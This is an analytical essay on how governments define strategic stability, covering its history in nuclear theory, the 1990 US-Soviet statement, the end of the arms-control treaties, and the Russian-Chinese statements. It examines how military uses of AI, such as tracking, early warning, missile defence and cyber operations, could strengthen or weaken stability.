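# Strategic stability and artificial intelligence: how governments define the terms and whether they can agree

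## What strategic stability means and how AI could affect it

Strategic stability is a term from nuclear policy. In its narrow sense, it means that no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Governments also use it far more loosely, for peace among the great powers or for international security in general. They now use it in statements about artificial intelligence (AI) too, so the value of a promise not to let AI harm strategic stability depends on what each signatory means by the term.

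Strategic stability in the narrow sense has two parts. Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms race stability is the absence of pressure to build more or different weapons to keep up with a rival. Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A government that is sure it can retaliate has no need to strike first and less reason to build more weapons.

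States protect that ability in different ways. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the main ones in a March 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places.

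### The fear of surprise attack

American strategists developed the idea of strategic stability in the 1950s, with Pearl Harbor still in mind. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), a collection of essays on the concept, credits a large part of this work to Albert Wohlstetter, who led a study of bomber bases at RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. The Air Force planned, in a crisis, to fly its bombers to overseas bases, fuel and arm them there, and send them on to the Soviet Union. Many of those bases were within Soviet reach, and the aircraft were parked close together beside the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter calculated that a Soviet strike with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each would destroy at least three quarters of the B-47 bombers sent to those bases.

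Owning nuclear weapons, then, was not enough to deter an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued that deterrence required "a capability to strike second". A journalist had claimed that ten American bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. To be able to strike second, a force had to do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

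Wohlstetter's paper was mostly about American weakness. Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, asked what happens when both sides are weak in this way. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could end up in a war because of what they expect of each other. Suppose each government would prefer peace, but would rather strike first than be struck first. If one sees a small chance that the other will attack, it has a slight reason to attack first. The other government can follow this reasoning, so it raises its own estimate of the danger and has a stronger reason to attack first. The first government can work this out in turn, and so small initial probabilities grow through a "multiplier" effect.

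Survivable weapons stop this chain from starting, because a government that will suffer retaliation anyway gains nothing by striking first. Schelling called the balance stable "when neither in striking first can destroy the other's ability to strike back". Oddly, this definition makes a weapon that can only hit cities "good" and one accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles "bad", because its owner is tempted to use it early and the rival, fearing that, is tempted to do the same. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the 1960s, told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets making their retaliatory forces invulnerable. When some senators wondered why he did not prefer an enemy open to attack, he answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they thought themselves vulnerable.

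But the theory had a weakness. As Colby and Gerson point out, American strategists assumed, on little or no evidence, that Moscow would react to signs of an attack the way Washington planned to. When the two governments met in Geneva in late 1958 to discuss preventing surprise attack, they could not agree on what to discuss. The Americans wanted a technical discussion of how to inspect weapons, while the Soviets also wanted disarmament steps, including a one-third cut in foreign troops in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The conference ended after five weeks without an agreement.

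### Three levels of meaning

The phrase "strategic stability" became a term of negotiation later. Arbatov (2022), in *Updating the concept of strategic stability*, dates it to the US-Soviet arms reduction talks of the late 1980s, and a joint statement of June 1990 defined it in terms of incentives for a first strike. Usage has spread well beyond that. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the talks on New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, observed three broad uses, which Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, sets out:

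- Most narrowly, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first and none to build up a nuclear force.
- More broadly, there is no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states.
- Most broadly, states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations, in a region or across the world.

What counts as a threat to stability depends on the level. At the first level, an imbalance in tanks and aircraft matters only if it pushes a state towards using nuclear weapons or building more of them. At the second, it matters in its own right because it could start a war. At the third, almost any serious quarrel counts as a threat.

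Acton prefers a definition even narrower than Warner's first level: a relationship is stable if neither side has reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. If a state losing a conventional war fires one nuclear weapon to frighten its opponent into stopping, Warner's first level counts that as instability whatever the motive, while Acton's definition counts it only if the state feared that its opponent was about to use nuclear weapons. The advantage of Acton's definition is that it treats crisis instability and arms race instability as the same reaction at different speeds. A frightened government can launch within minutes, disperse its missile trucks within days, move existing missiles within months, or build new ones over years. According to Acton, Nikita Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly because he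 had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before.

Critics, including Wohlstetter himself by 1988, have long objected that wars start for political reasons, not because of the layout of missile bases. Acton accepts this but argues that if relations have already broken down for some other reason, it is much better that nobody feels pressure to shoot first. That seems right, and it also limits what anyone should claim about AI, which can increase or reduce that pressure but is unlikely to cause the underlying dispute.

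Governments have rarely defined the term so carefully. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text, by Acton's count, without defining them. Scholars who compare countries need a common definition. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, uses Warner's first level as its baseline, while calling it one of the narrowest definitions available.

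### Four routes from AI to stability

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to software that does tasks for which people need perception or judgement, though official definitions vary. Most current systems use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) considers AI together with autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input.

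Nuclear forces have many uses for such software, most of which have little to do with launching weapons. Participants in a Washington roundtable identified eight, ranging from weapons research and maintenance to directing forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). AI could affect stability most directly in four ways, which relate to Wohlstetter's hurdles: surviving the attack, deciding and communicating, and getting through defences.

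**Finding hidden forces.** Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can go through. An AI system trained on pictures of missile trucks could sort that data quickly and shrink the area where a truck might be. The size of the area matters because, in most unclassified models, the attacker covers all of it with nuclear warheads, and it has a limited number of them. To find submarines, a system could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar.

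Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would allow a disarming strike. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The side hiding its weapons also has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks, and loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* reviews quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) offers a real improvement, and an incremental one. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, argues that AI-assisted research could change the situation by the mid-2030s. Much of this disagreement is about timing, because countermeasures work if the defender can adopt them before the attacker exploits an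 advance. Lalwani allows that a very fast jump in AI could change the calculation.

The same tools can help the side that is hiding. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that undersea sensors and autonomous craft can protect missile submarines from vessels trying to track them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, add that the tools can also provide new ways to deceive an adversary.

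However, a rival's AI programme can harm stability in the narrow sense before the technology can find a submarine, and even if it never can. Boulanin and colleagues describe a state that sees an adversary investing in AI, perhaps for purposes unconnected with nuclear weapons, and concludes that its own second strike will be at risk some years later. It may respond with more missiles or a higher state of alert.

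**Warning and decisions.** Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a government warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. AI could speed up reading sensor data and drafting options, but one panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable observed that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels work slowly. NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, interviewed 32 experts after its advisers raised the separate concern that a "human in the loop" may not be enough if AI makes the information that person sees unreliable.

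But AI might also reduce an old problem, bad information. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained that meteors and electronic disturbances showed up on radar screens. He described how both sides could send up bombers on such false alarms, which could then meet over the Arctic and each take the other for an attack. Software that could tell a meteor from a missile would make that accident less likely. It could also give leaders more time to think, unless commanders used the time gained to set an earlier deadline.

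**Conventional strike and missile defence.** Acton writes that potential adversaries of the United States commonly fear that it could destroy most of their nuclear weapons on the ground with accurate non-nuclear missiles, then use missile defences to intercept the few they manage to launch. AI could help with both steps, by identifying targets for the strike and by helping interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys. Missile defence remains the harder of the two. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the system must track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and intercept them within half an hour. It must also learn what decoys look like from data that the adversary has good reason to falsify.

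Whether a better defence adds to stability or reduces it depends largely on what it protects. Defending cities threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, whereas defending missile silos protects a country's own ability to do so. *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, by Krause, Peh and Warren, therefore lists AI in Russian air and missile defence, and autonomous weapons that guard silos against saboteurs, among developments that could add to stability by making Russia's arsenal more survivable.

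AI could help an attacker disrupt an enemy's nuclear command network. If the attacker can block the order to launch, it doesn't need to find the missiles. The American command system has more than 150 component systems, and Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks. An intruder might disable early-warning systems or delay launch orders, and even a short delay would give the attacker more time to find missile-carrying trucks and submarines. But the intruder would have to stay inside the network undetected and could never rehearse the attack on it, because a rehearsal would look like the start of a war.

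AI can help defenders find and repair the same flaws, which the roundtable's organisers put among the lower-risk uses. Other safeguards are more worrying because they give up some human control over retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack had wiped out the leadership. In a wargame that Krause and colleagues cite, teams who knew that their command networks had cyber weaknesses turned to "dead hand" orders and similar automation to protect their second strike.

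### Doctrine, arms control and confidence-building

Governments have three main instruments for dealing with such dangers. One is doctrine, a government's official statement of what its forces are for and when it would use them. Doctrine affects how a rival interprets a new technology. For example, a tracking system looks more threatening if its owner's doctrine calls for destroying enemy missiles early.

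Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with a way to check compliance. It does not require disarmament. Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used account in 1961, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) discusses alongside forgotten alternatives. They began by observing that military rivals share "strong elements of mutual interest in the avoidance of a war". Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) argues that this shared interest might lead enemies to cooperate to make each other's retaliatory forces more secure.

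AI is hard to cover in agreements that rely on inspectors counting things. In a paper for the 2026 roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment noted that nuclear inspectors can say roughly how much uranium or plutonium is significant. Nobody has a comparable figure for the computing power needed to produce a dangerous AI system, and data and training methods also matter.

A confidence-building measure is a less demanding, voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes intentions clearer without limiting weapons. Such measures still require some agreement about what the danger is. An early attempt was President Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, under which the two superpowers would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Moscow refused, arguing among other things that the pictures would help an attacker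 choose targets.

The roundtable's advice for discussing AI was to "specify the function, specify the system, specify the human role". Official texts are rarely that specific, and readers need to check what a text defines and whether two rivals applying the definition would get the same answer. For example, a government might promise not to use AI in ways that undermine strategic stability, then use an AI system to pick out tanks and air defences for conventional missiles. A government thinking at Warner's first level would ask whether the system could also find nuclear launchers, while one thinking at the second would ask whether it made a conventional war easier to start. Both could examine the same software in good faith and disagree about whether the promise had been broken.

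## The 1990 US-Soviet statement: a definition two rivals shared

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a fairly exact account of strategic stability in 1990. At a summit in Washington on 1 June, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a joint statement about the arms talks they planned to hold after START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that their negotiators were finishing. The new talks would aim to make nuclear forces more survivable, remove incentives for a first strike, and reach "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The statement also names two measures: putting fewer warheads on each missile or bomber, and giving priority to "highly survivable systems".

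Russian specialists disagree about whether the 1990 statement defines strategic stability. Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general who worked on START, holds that it contains no definition and that nobody set out to write one. Alexei Arbatov, who advised the Soviet delegation, told Anufriev (2024), in *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*, that the text was a convoluted compromise between the two governments, and apparently between factions inside each. He said a careful reader can still find the definition in it, which is that neither side has an incentive to strike first, and that the other provisions are ways to achieve this. Koltunov is right that the text has no formal definition, since no sentence begins "strategic stability means", but either government could use it to judge whether any weapon made a first strike more tempting. PIR Center links the statement to "first-strike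 stability", the part of crisis stability that depends on the weapons' technical capabilities.

### Why warheads per missile mattered

In the 1970s the two governments had negotiated on the principle of "equality and equal security", which Arbatov calls amorphous and subjective. In practice it meant roughly equal forces. That decade both sides also began deploying missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs). Each side soon had far more warheads than the other had missiles and bombers to aim at, so equal numbers no longer protected either side.

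An example with invented numbers shows the danger. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads, so an attacker needs 200 warheads to destroy them all. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can do this with 20 missiles, destroying 1,000 warheads and keeping 80 missiles in reserve. If every missile carries one warhead, firing all 100 would destroy only 50 silos, leaving the attacker with no missiles and its rival with 50.

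If it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, a missile carrying more than two destroys more than one enemy missile on average, so the side that strikes first loses fewer missiles than it destroys. With exactly two warheads per missile the exchange is even, and with fewer the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. Equal cuts don't change this. If both sides go down to 50 missiles with ten warheads each, either side can destroy the other's 50 with ten of its own. Negotiators could therefore halve both arsenals without reducing the incentive to strike first, which is why the 1990 statement addresses the structure of the forces as well as their size.

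The preference for survivable systems works on the target instead, because an attacker can't simply assign two warheads to a missile that moves.

### How the two sides reached agreement

The statement drew on eight years of work. The START talks opened in Geneva in the summer of 1982, Soviet negotiators walked out in December 1983, and new talks began in March 1985 (Cameron, *Negotiating Primacy*, 2025). By 1990 each delegation knew in detail which of its weapons worried the other. Because there were only two sides, each could judge a proposed limit by comparing its own forces with one other arsenal.

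The two sides also had weapons they could count. The American Presidency Project's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on the Treaty on Strategic Offensive Arms* (1990), a companion text of the same day, lists the main START limits. Each side could have up to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads. No more than 154 of the missiles could be "heavy", the largest Soviet type, and no more than 1,100 of the warheads could be on mobile land-based missiles. The two sides would conduct twelve kinds of on-site inspection, including short-notice visits to count the warheads on a missile, and put identifying tags on mobile missiles.

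Even so, the count depended on rules the negotiators had to invent. A bomber carrying ordinary nuclear bombs counted as one warhead, however many it held. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as 10, though it could carry 20. According to Cameron, US officials thought these rules would let the United States deploy as many as 9,500 warheads, and the Soviet Union about 7,000, under the 6,000-warhead ceiling.

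START's limits did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles. The Americans planned to put large numbers of non-nuclear ones on ships and submarines, and argued that nobody could tell them from the nuclear version. Each side instead promised to declare each year how many nuclear ones it planned to deploy, up to a maximum of 880, with no inspections. This is probably the closest START came to the problem of AI software that can identify both tanks and nuclear launchers.

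The statement was harder to draft than the finished text suggests. A *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian records that in May 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that START had settled the question of heavy missiles as far as Moscow was concerned. He suggested that any future limits on them could go into the statement on later talks. So the statement had to deal with disputes that the treaty couldn't settle.

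According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a later drafting session, Reginald Bartholomew, leading for the Americans, wanted the future talks to aim at banning multiple-warhead missiles, first the mobile ones and eventually all land-based ones. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, would agree to discuss these weapons but not to commit to an outcome in advance. "Mobility guarantees survivability, which contributes to stability," he said. He kept asking about Trident II, a new American submarine missile that he considered as accurate as any first-strike weapon. The Soviets offered to add "for example, mobile ICBMs" (intercontinental ballistic missiles) after the phrase about survivable systems, and the American negotiator Richard Burt replied that submarine missiles were a better example, but the published text contains neither.

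The two governments also disagreed about missile defence. The United States wanted the statement to describe a "cooperative transition" to a "proper balance" between offence and defence, which fitted the hope of Ronald Reagan, Bush's predecessor, that defences would one day replace the threat of retaliation. Karpov refused, and both he and his American counterpart said at one point that there might be no statement at all. The final text referred to "an appropriate relationship" between offence and defence, which each government could interpret in its own way.

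Cameron goes further and argues that the two sides never shared a conception of stability. In his account, both used the term to promote what they already wanted, and Washington won. By American estimates, 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles in 1980, against 24 per cent of American ones, so limits on large land-based missiles fell mostly on the Soviet force. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." Of the five disputes Cameron follows from 1985 to the signing of the treaty in 1991, the United States won three outright and got the better of a compromise on sea-launched cruise missiles. Moscow won only the right to keep mobile missiles.

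This is strong evidence that bargaining power settled what went into START, but weaker evidence that the definition was empty. The two governments shared a test, though each preferred to apply it to the other's weapons. Karpov criticised Trident II by the same standard that Bartholomew applied to Soviet heavy missiles. He had a point, because Trident II was safe at sea but accurate enough to destroy silos, which made it a "bad" weapon in Schelling's terms. Cameron also reports that experts in the Soviet foreign ministry agreed that their own country's silo-based missiles with many warheads were vulnerable and therefore destabilising.

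### AI as a technological breakthrough

The 1990 statement mentions technology twice. Future talks on offence and defence were to take "development of new technologies" into account. The two governments also promised further confidence-building measures to reduce the chance of nuclear war through "accident, miscalculation, terrorism, or unexpected technological breakthrough". They did not list any technologies or say how to decide when a breakthrough had happened. The new technology they had argued about most was the American plan for missile defences in space, but the wording is open enough that the test can be applied to AI unchanged.

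Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, the kind of force that the 1990 measures favour. Its rival can locate and destroy 10 of them in a surprise attack, and has defences that can stop 40 warheads. The surviving 90 launchers fire, and 50 warheads get through. If better AI tracking lets the rival locate and destroy 60 launchers instead, 40 survive, and the defences stop all 40 of their warheads.

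| Warheads that get through | No missile defence | Defence stops 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival destroys 10 launchers | 90 | 50 |
| Rival destroys 60 launchers | 40 | 0 |

Better tracking alone leaves 40 warheads for retaliation, and the defence alone leaves 50. Together they leave none, so it made sense for the negotiators to insist on discussing offence and defence in relation to each other. By the 1990 test, the tracking software is destabilising, even though it isn't a weapon and neither side has built a new missile.

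The state with the launchers would have reason to build more. To get 50 warheads through again, against a rival that still finds 60 per cent of its launchers, it would need 225 launchers, because it would lose 135 and the rival would intercept 40 of the 90 warheads it fired. Or it could plan to launch earlier. The same software thus weakens both arms race stability and crisis stability. Real attacks would be far less predictable. No defence stops a fixed number of warheads, and a government considering such a strike would have to be right about all 60 launchers at once.

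Verification is the worse problem for an agreement. An inspector would count 100 launchers and 100 warheads both before and after the change. Nobody can count how many of those launchers a rival's software would find, and the rival may not know either until it tries to find them.

START's rules for mobile missiles illustrate the difficulty. The Americans first wanted to ban these missiles because they were hard to count, although officials admitted internally that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. The final rules confined groups of up to ten missiles to areas of five square kilometres. The missiles could disperse over areas of up to 125,000 square kilometres, but the other side had to be told in advance. Cameron points out that these limits made the missiles easier to verify but also easier to track and attack. Good AI tracking would worsen this trade-off, since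 information that helps an inspector confirm the number of launchers could also help a targeting system find them.

### The end of the treaties

The shared meaning began to loosen almost at once. When Bush and Gorbachev signed START in Moscow in July 1991, Gorbachev proposed "a new concept of strategic stability" that would take in Europe's political and economic stability, southern Africa, India and China, and went on to water supplies and population growth. Bush answered the topics one by one and did not mention the concept. (Russia later adopted a wider definition of its own.)

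Arms control stayed closer to the 1990 text for a while. The two countries signed START II in 1993. It would have banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but it never entered into force. Arbatov, who sat in the Russian parliament at the time, recalls that the ban hit Russia "in the most sensitive area", its large land-based missiles, and that replacing them with submarines or single-warhead missiles would have been expensive.

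Missile defence caused the deeper break. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had restricted defences against long-range missiles, and Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin built their account of stability around it in June 2000. In the sixteen-point *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000), the presidents called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability" and agreed that offensive and defensive arms could not be considered in isolation from each other. They did not mention first strikes. In 1990 the two governments had agreed on a condition to aim for, whereas these principles tied stability to one treaty. The presidents also gave grounds for changing that treaty by describing the spread of missiles to other countries as a potentially significant change in the strategic situation.

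The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Putin renounced START II in response. But judged by the 1990 definition, the withdrawal did less damage than Russian protests implied. Arbatov noted in 2024 that the United States still had fewer interceptors in Alaska and California than the treaty had allowed, and that Russian missiles could easily overcome them. Russia had, however, lost any assurance that this would remain true.

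New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, returned to numerical limits. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent, but did not restrict missile defence. The two governments extended it in early 2021. That June, Biden and Putin (2021), in *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia*, announced a "Strategic Stability Dialogue" to prepare for future arms control. The term "strategic stability" appears only in the title of their three-paragraph statement and in the name of the dialogue. They left its meaning open, perhaps sensibly, since the dialogue could work it out. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the talks before they produced an agreement.

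New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits informally for another year. Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. In December 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had just promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but there were still no negotiations on a replacement for New START, as the Arms Control Association noted in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

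Without a treaty, both countries can quickly undo what the 1990 statement set out to achieve. Arbatov estimated in 2024 that American Trident missiles carried four or five warheads each and had room for eight to twelve, and that 200 land-based Minuteman missiles could each carry three warheads instead of one. If it also added bomber weapons, the United States could roughly double its deployed warheads, to about 3,500. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate that Russia might add warheads faster.

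The failure lay mostly in the political agreement behind the definition, not in the definition itself. Between START and New START, by Arbatov's figures, the two countries cut their strategic warheads to about a seventh and their missiles and bombers to about a third. Up to 70 per cent of the remaining warheads were on submarines or, in Russia's case, also on mobile launchers. The end of the Cold War and a shortage of money would have brought large cuts anyway, but the forces that remained were broadly of the kind the 1990 text called for. New START's expiry in 2026 did not come from a disagreement about what stability means. The United States objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks and said that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

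PONARS Eurasia's *Smoke & Mirrors* attributes the term's later loss of meaning to domestic politics, which also suggests that the governments were more at fault than the wording. But the clause calling for "an appropriate relationship" between offence and defence was weak from the start. Bush and Gorbachev could agree on it only because neither had to say what was appropriate, and it was the first part of the definition to fail. Any government that wanted to use the 1990 test against a rival's AI tracking system would have to rely on the same clause, since tracking is most dangerous when the rival also has defences.

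## Russian doctrine and the Russian-Chinese statements since 2016

On 25 June 2016, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping signed a joint statement in Beijing that gave strategic stability a far wider meaning than the 1990 one. They wrote that most of the world treats it as a purely military concept about nuclear weapons, and that this view ignores how broad and varied today's strategic problems are. China Daily's *全球战略稳定(quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng)* (2016), a column explaining the Chinese phrase, reported that they had called the nuclear concept "outdated". That word is a fair summary, but it does not appear in the French version of the statement, the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 8 juillet 2016* (2016).

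The presidents proposed to treat strategic stability as a condition of international relations, with political and military requirements:

- Politically, all states should follow international law and the UN Charter on the use of force and coercive measures. They should respect each other's legitimate interests when settling crises, and oppose interference in other states' political affairs.
- Militarily, all states should keep their forces at the minimum that national security requires. They should avoid steps, such as building up forces or enlarging alliances, that others might perceive as a threat and feel forced to counter. They should settle differences through dialogue.

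Neither requirement mentions nuclear weapons. The 2016 conditions are close to the broadest of Warner's three levels, peaceful and harmonious relations, and can easily give the opposite result to the 1990 test. Suppose two rivals have missile submarines that nobody can find, and one of them funds opposition parties in the other. Their relationship is stable by the 1990 test, but the interference violates the 2016 conditions. Or suppose two friendly governments keep all their missiles in a few unprotected silos. They might meet every 2016 condition, yet if they fell out, each would have a strong reason to fire first.

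In *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について*, Yamaguchi (2025) contrasts this approach with the American one, which centres on crisis stability and arms race stability. China has long held that strategic stability includes the wider political relationship between two countries. Yamaguchi, who works at Japan's defence research institute, also sees a resemblance to Soviet thinking. Gorbachev's 1991 proposal was similarly broad, extending even to water supplies.

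### From a definition to a list

In the 2016 statement, Putin and Xi also objected by name to two American missile defence systems, Aegis Ashore in Europe and THAAD in Asia, and to Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for accurate long-range conventional weapons.

Russia and China signed a second statement on strategic stability on 5 June 2019, which is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 June 2019* (2019). It reaffirmed the 2016 principles but was mostly about treaties that the United States had left or was leaving. These included the ABM Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the second of which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

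Near the end of the statement, the two governments wrote that new science and its military use "might also have an adverse impact on global strategic stability" and change how wars are fought. They promised to study regulation together and asked the UN to look into legal rules. They did not mention AI, but this passage comes closer than anything in the later statements to linking a technology like AI with stability.

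The third statement, of 8 May 2025, is much more detailed about weapons. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), the two governments objected mainly to:

- alliances that expand close to the borders of other nuclear powers and seek permanent footholds there;
- ground-launched missiles that nuclear powers deploy abroad, with short flight times to targets in other nuclear-armed states;
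- Golden Dome, the American plan for a missile defence against any attacker, including "peer and near-peer adversaries";
- weapons in space, including orbiting interceptors, and official policies that treat space as a "warfighting domain";
- nuclear sharing, in which non-nuclear allies provide bases and aircraft for another country's nuclear weapons, and extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to protect its allies with such weapons.

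Russia and China also condemned the use of commercial satellites in other countries' wars, and plans under AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, for military facilities in Australia that would support nuclear forces.

Much of this list describes the kind of attack that, according to Acton, America's rivals commonly fear. Accurate conventional missiles, here perhaps alongside nuclear ones, would strike first, and missile defences would then stop the "radically weakened retaliatory strike". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* notes that this is more specific than the two countries' earlier criticism. The argument itself is old. American and Soviet negotiators linked offence to defence for the same reason in 1990, and Russia and China complained in 2025 that Golden Dome rejected the "inseparable interrelationship"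 between them. The most precise part of the statement therefore relies on the narrow definition, even though the statement belongs to the wide tradition.

### AI in the 2025 and 2026 texts

The 2025 statement has one sentence on AI. In it, Russia and China note "the need for further cooperation" on military applications of AI, both with each other and in multilateral talks, primarily in the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. The sentence comes between the complaint about AUKUS and a paragraph on biological weapons, far from the main account of what threatens stability. The two governments do not mention whether AI could help an enemy find truck-mounted missiles, speed up a decision to launch or improve missile defences.

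The omission is odd because several of the dangers they described would depend partly on such software. They condemned "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and "left-of-launch" attacks, which disable a missile before it takes off, and tracking software would help with both. Putin and Xi said more about AI in a general statement on bilateral relations issued the same day. Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025) reports that this statement backed a central role for the UN and respect for national sovereignty in governing AI.

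At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Putin and Xi covered strategic stability in several paragraphs of a long statement about their whole relationship, rather than in a separate statement. The text changed little, and they declared that the assessments of 2025 "remain relevant", according to the machine translation in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. They again criticized Golden Dome, which Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026) describes as a system of interceptors on the ground and in space. They also blamed Washington for not keeping New START's limits voluntarily, called for an end to nuclear sharing, and expressed concern about Japan's stocks of nuclear material.

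The Polish research centre OSW (2026) considers this the first time China has publicly endorsed the key elements of Russia's policy towards Europe, particularly on military matters. If OSW is right, the shared list is growing partly because each government is adopting the other's regional complaints.

The 2026 statement has a longer passage on AI, but it addresses stability no more directly. The two governments described AI as a major influence on economic and social change, and opposed its use by "some countries" as a "geopolitical tool" to preserve their dominance. The single sentence on military applications reaffirms bilateral and multilateral cooperation on them and again mentions the Geneva group.

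Lozinskaya (2026), writing for the Asia Society, found the pledge on military applications alarming, but the wording also supports a milder reading. In 2025 the two countries promised to cooperate on "the issues of" military AI, which could mean only coordinating their positions, and the only forum either text names is diplomatic. Still, neither sentence rules out joint work on weapons.

### Russia's own doctrine

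Russian documents used the wide sense before the statements with China. Collin McDowell's PIR Center study compares official doctrines because, McDowell reasons, a country's leaders have approved every word of them. Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine put "attempts to destabilize the situation in individual states and regions" in the same item as undermining strategic stability. McDowell takes this as a reference to the colour revolutions, the protest movements that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. But elsewhere, the doctrine lists maintaining strategic stability alongside nuclear deterrence as a task for the armed forces, which sounds like the older sense.

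The 2014 doctrine uses the term "strategic stability" only once and mostly replaces it with "global and regional stability". It also adds a danger relevant to AI, namely the use of information technology against a state's sovereignty and political independence. McDowell concludes that Moscow sees control over information inside Russia as a factor in strategic stability.

Russia sets out its principles of nuclear deterrence in a separate document. The term "strategic stability" appears in neither the 2020 version (in CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation*, 2020) nor the current one (the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, 2024). But both list the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces are meant to neutralise, so they show what Moscow officially fears.

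The 2020 list had six items:

- forces near Russia's borders that include the means to deliver nuclear weapons;
- missile defences, medium-range missiles, accurate conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons, combat drones and directed-energy weapons such as lasers;
- missile defences and strike systems in space;
- other states' nuclear, chemical and biological weapons;
- the uncontrolled spread of nuclear weapons;
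- nuclear weapons on the territory of non-nuclear states.

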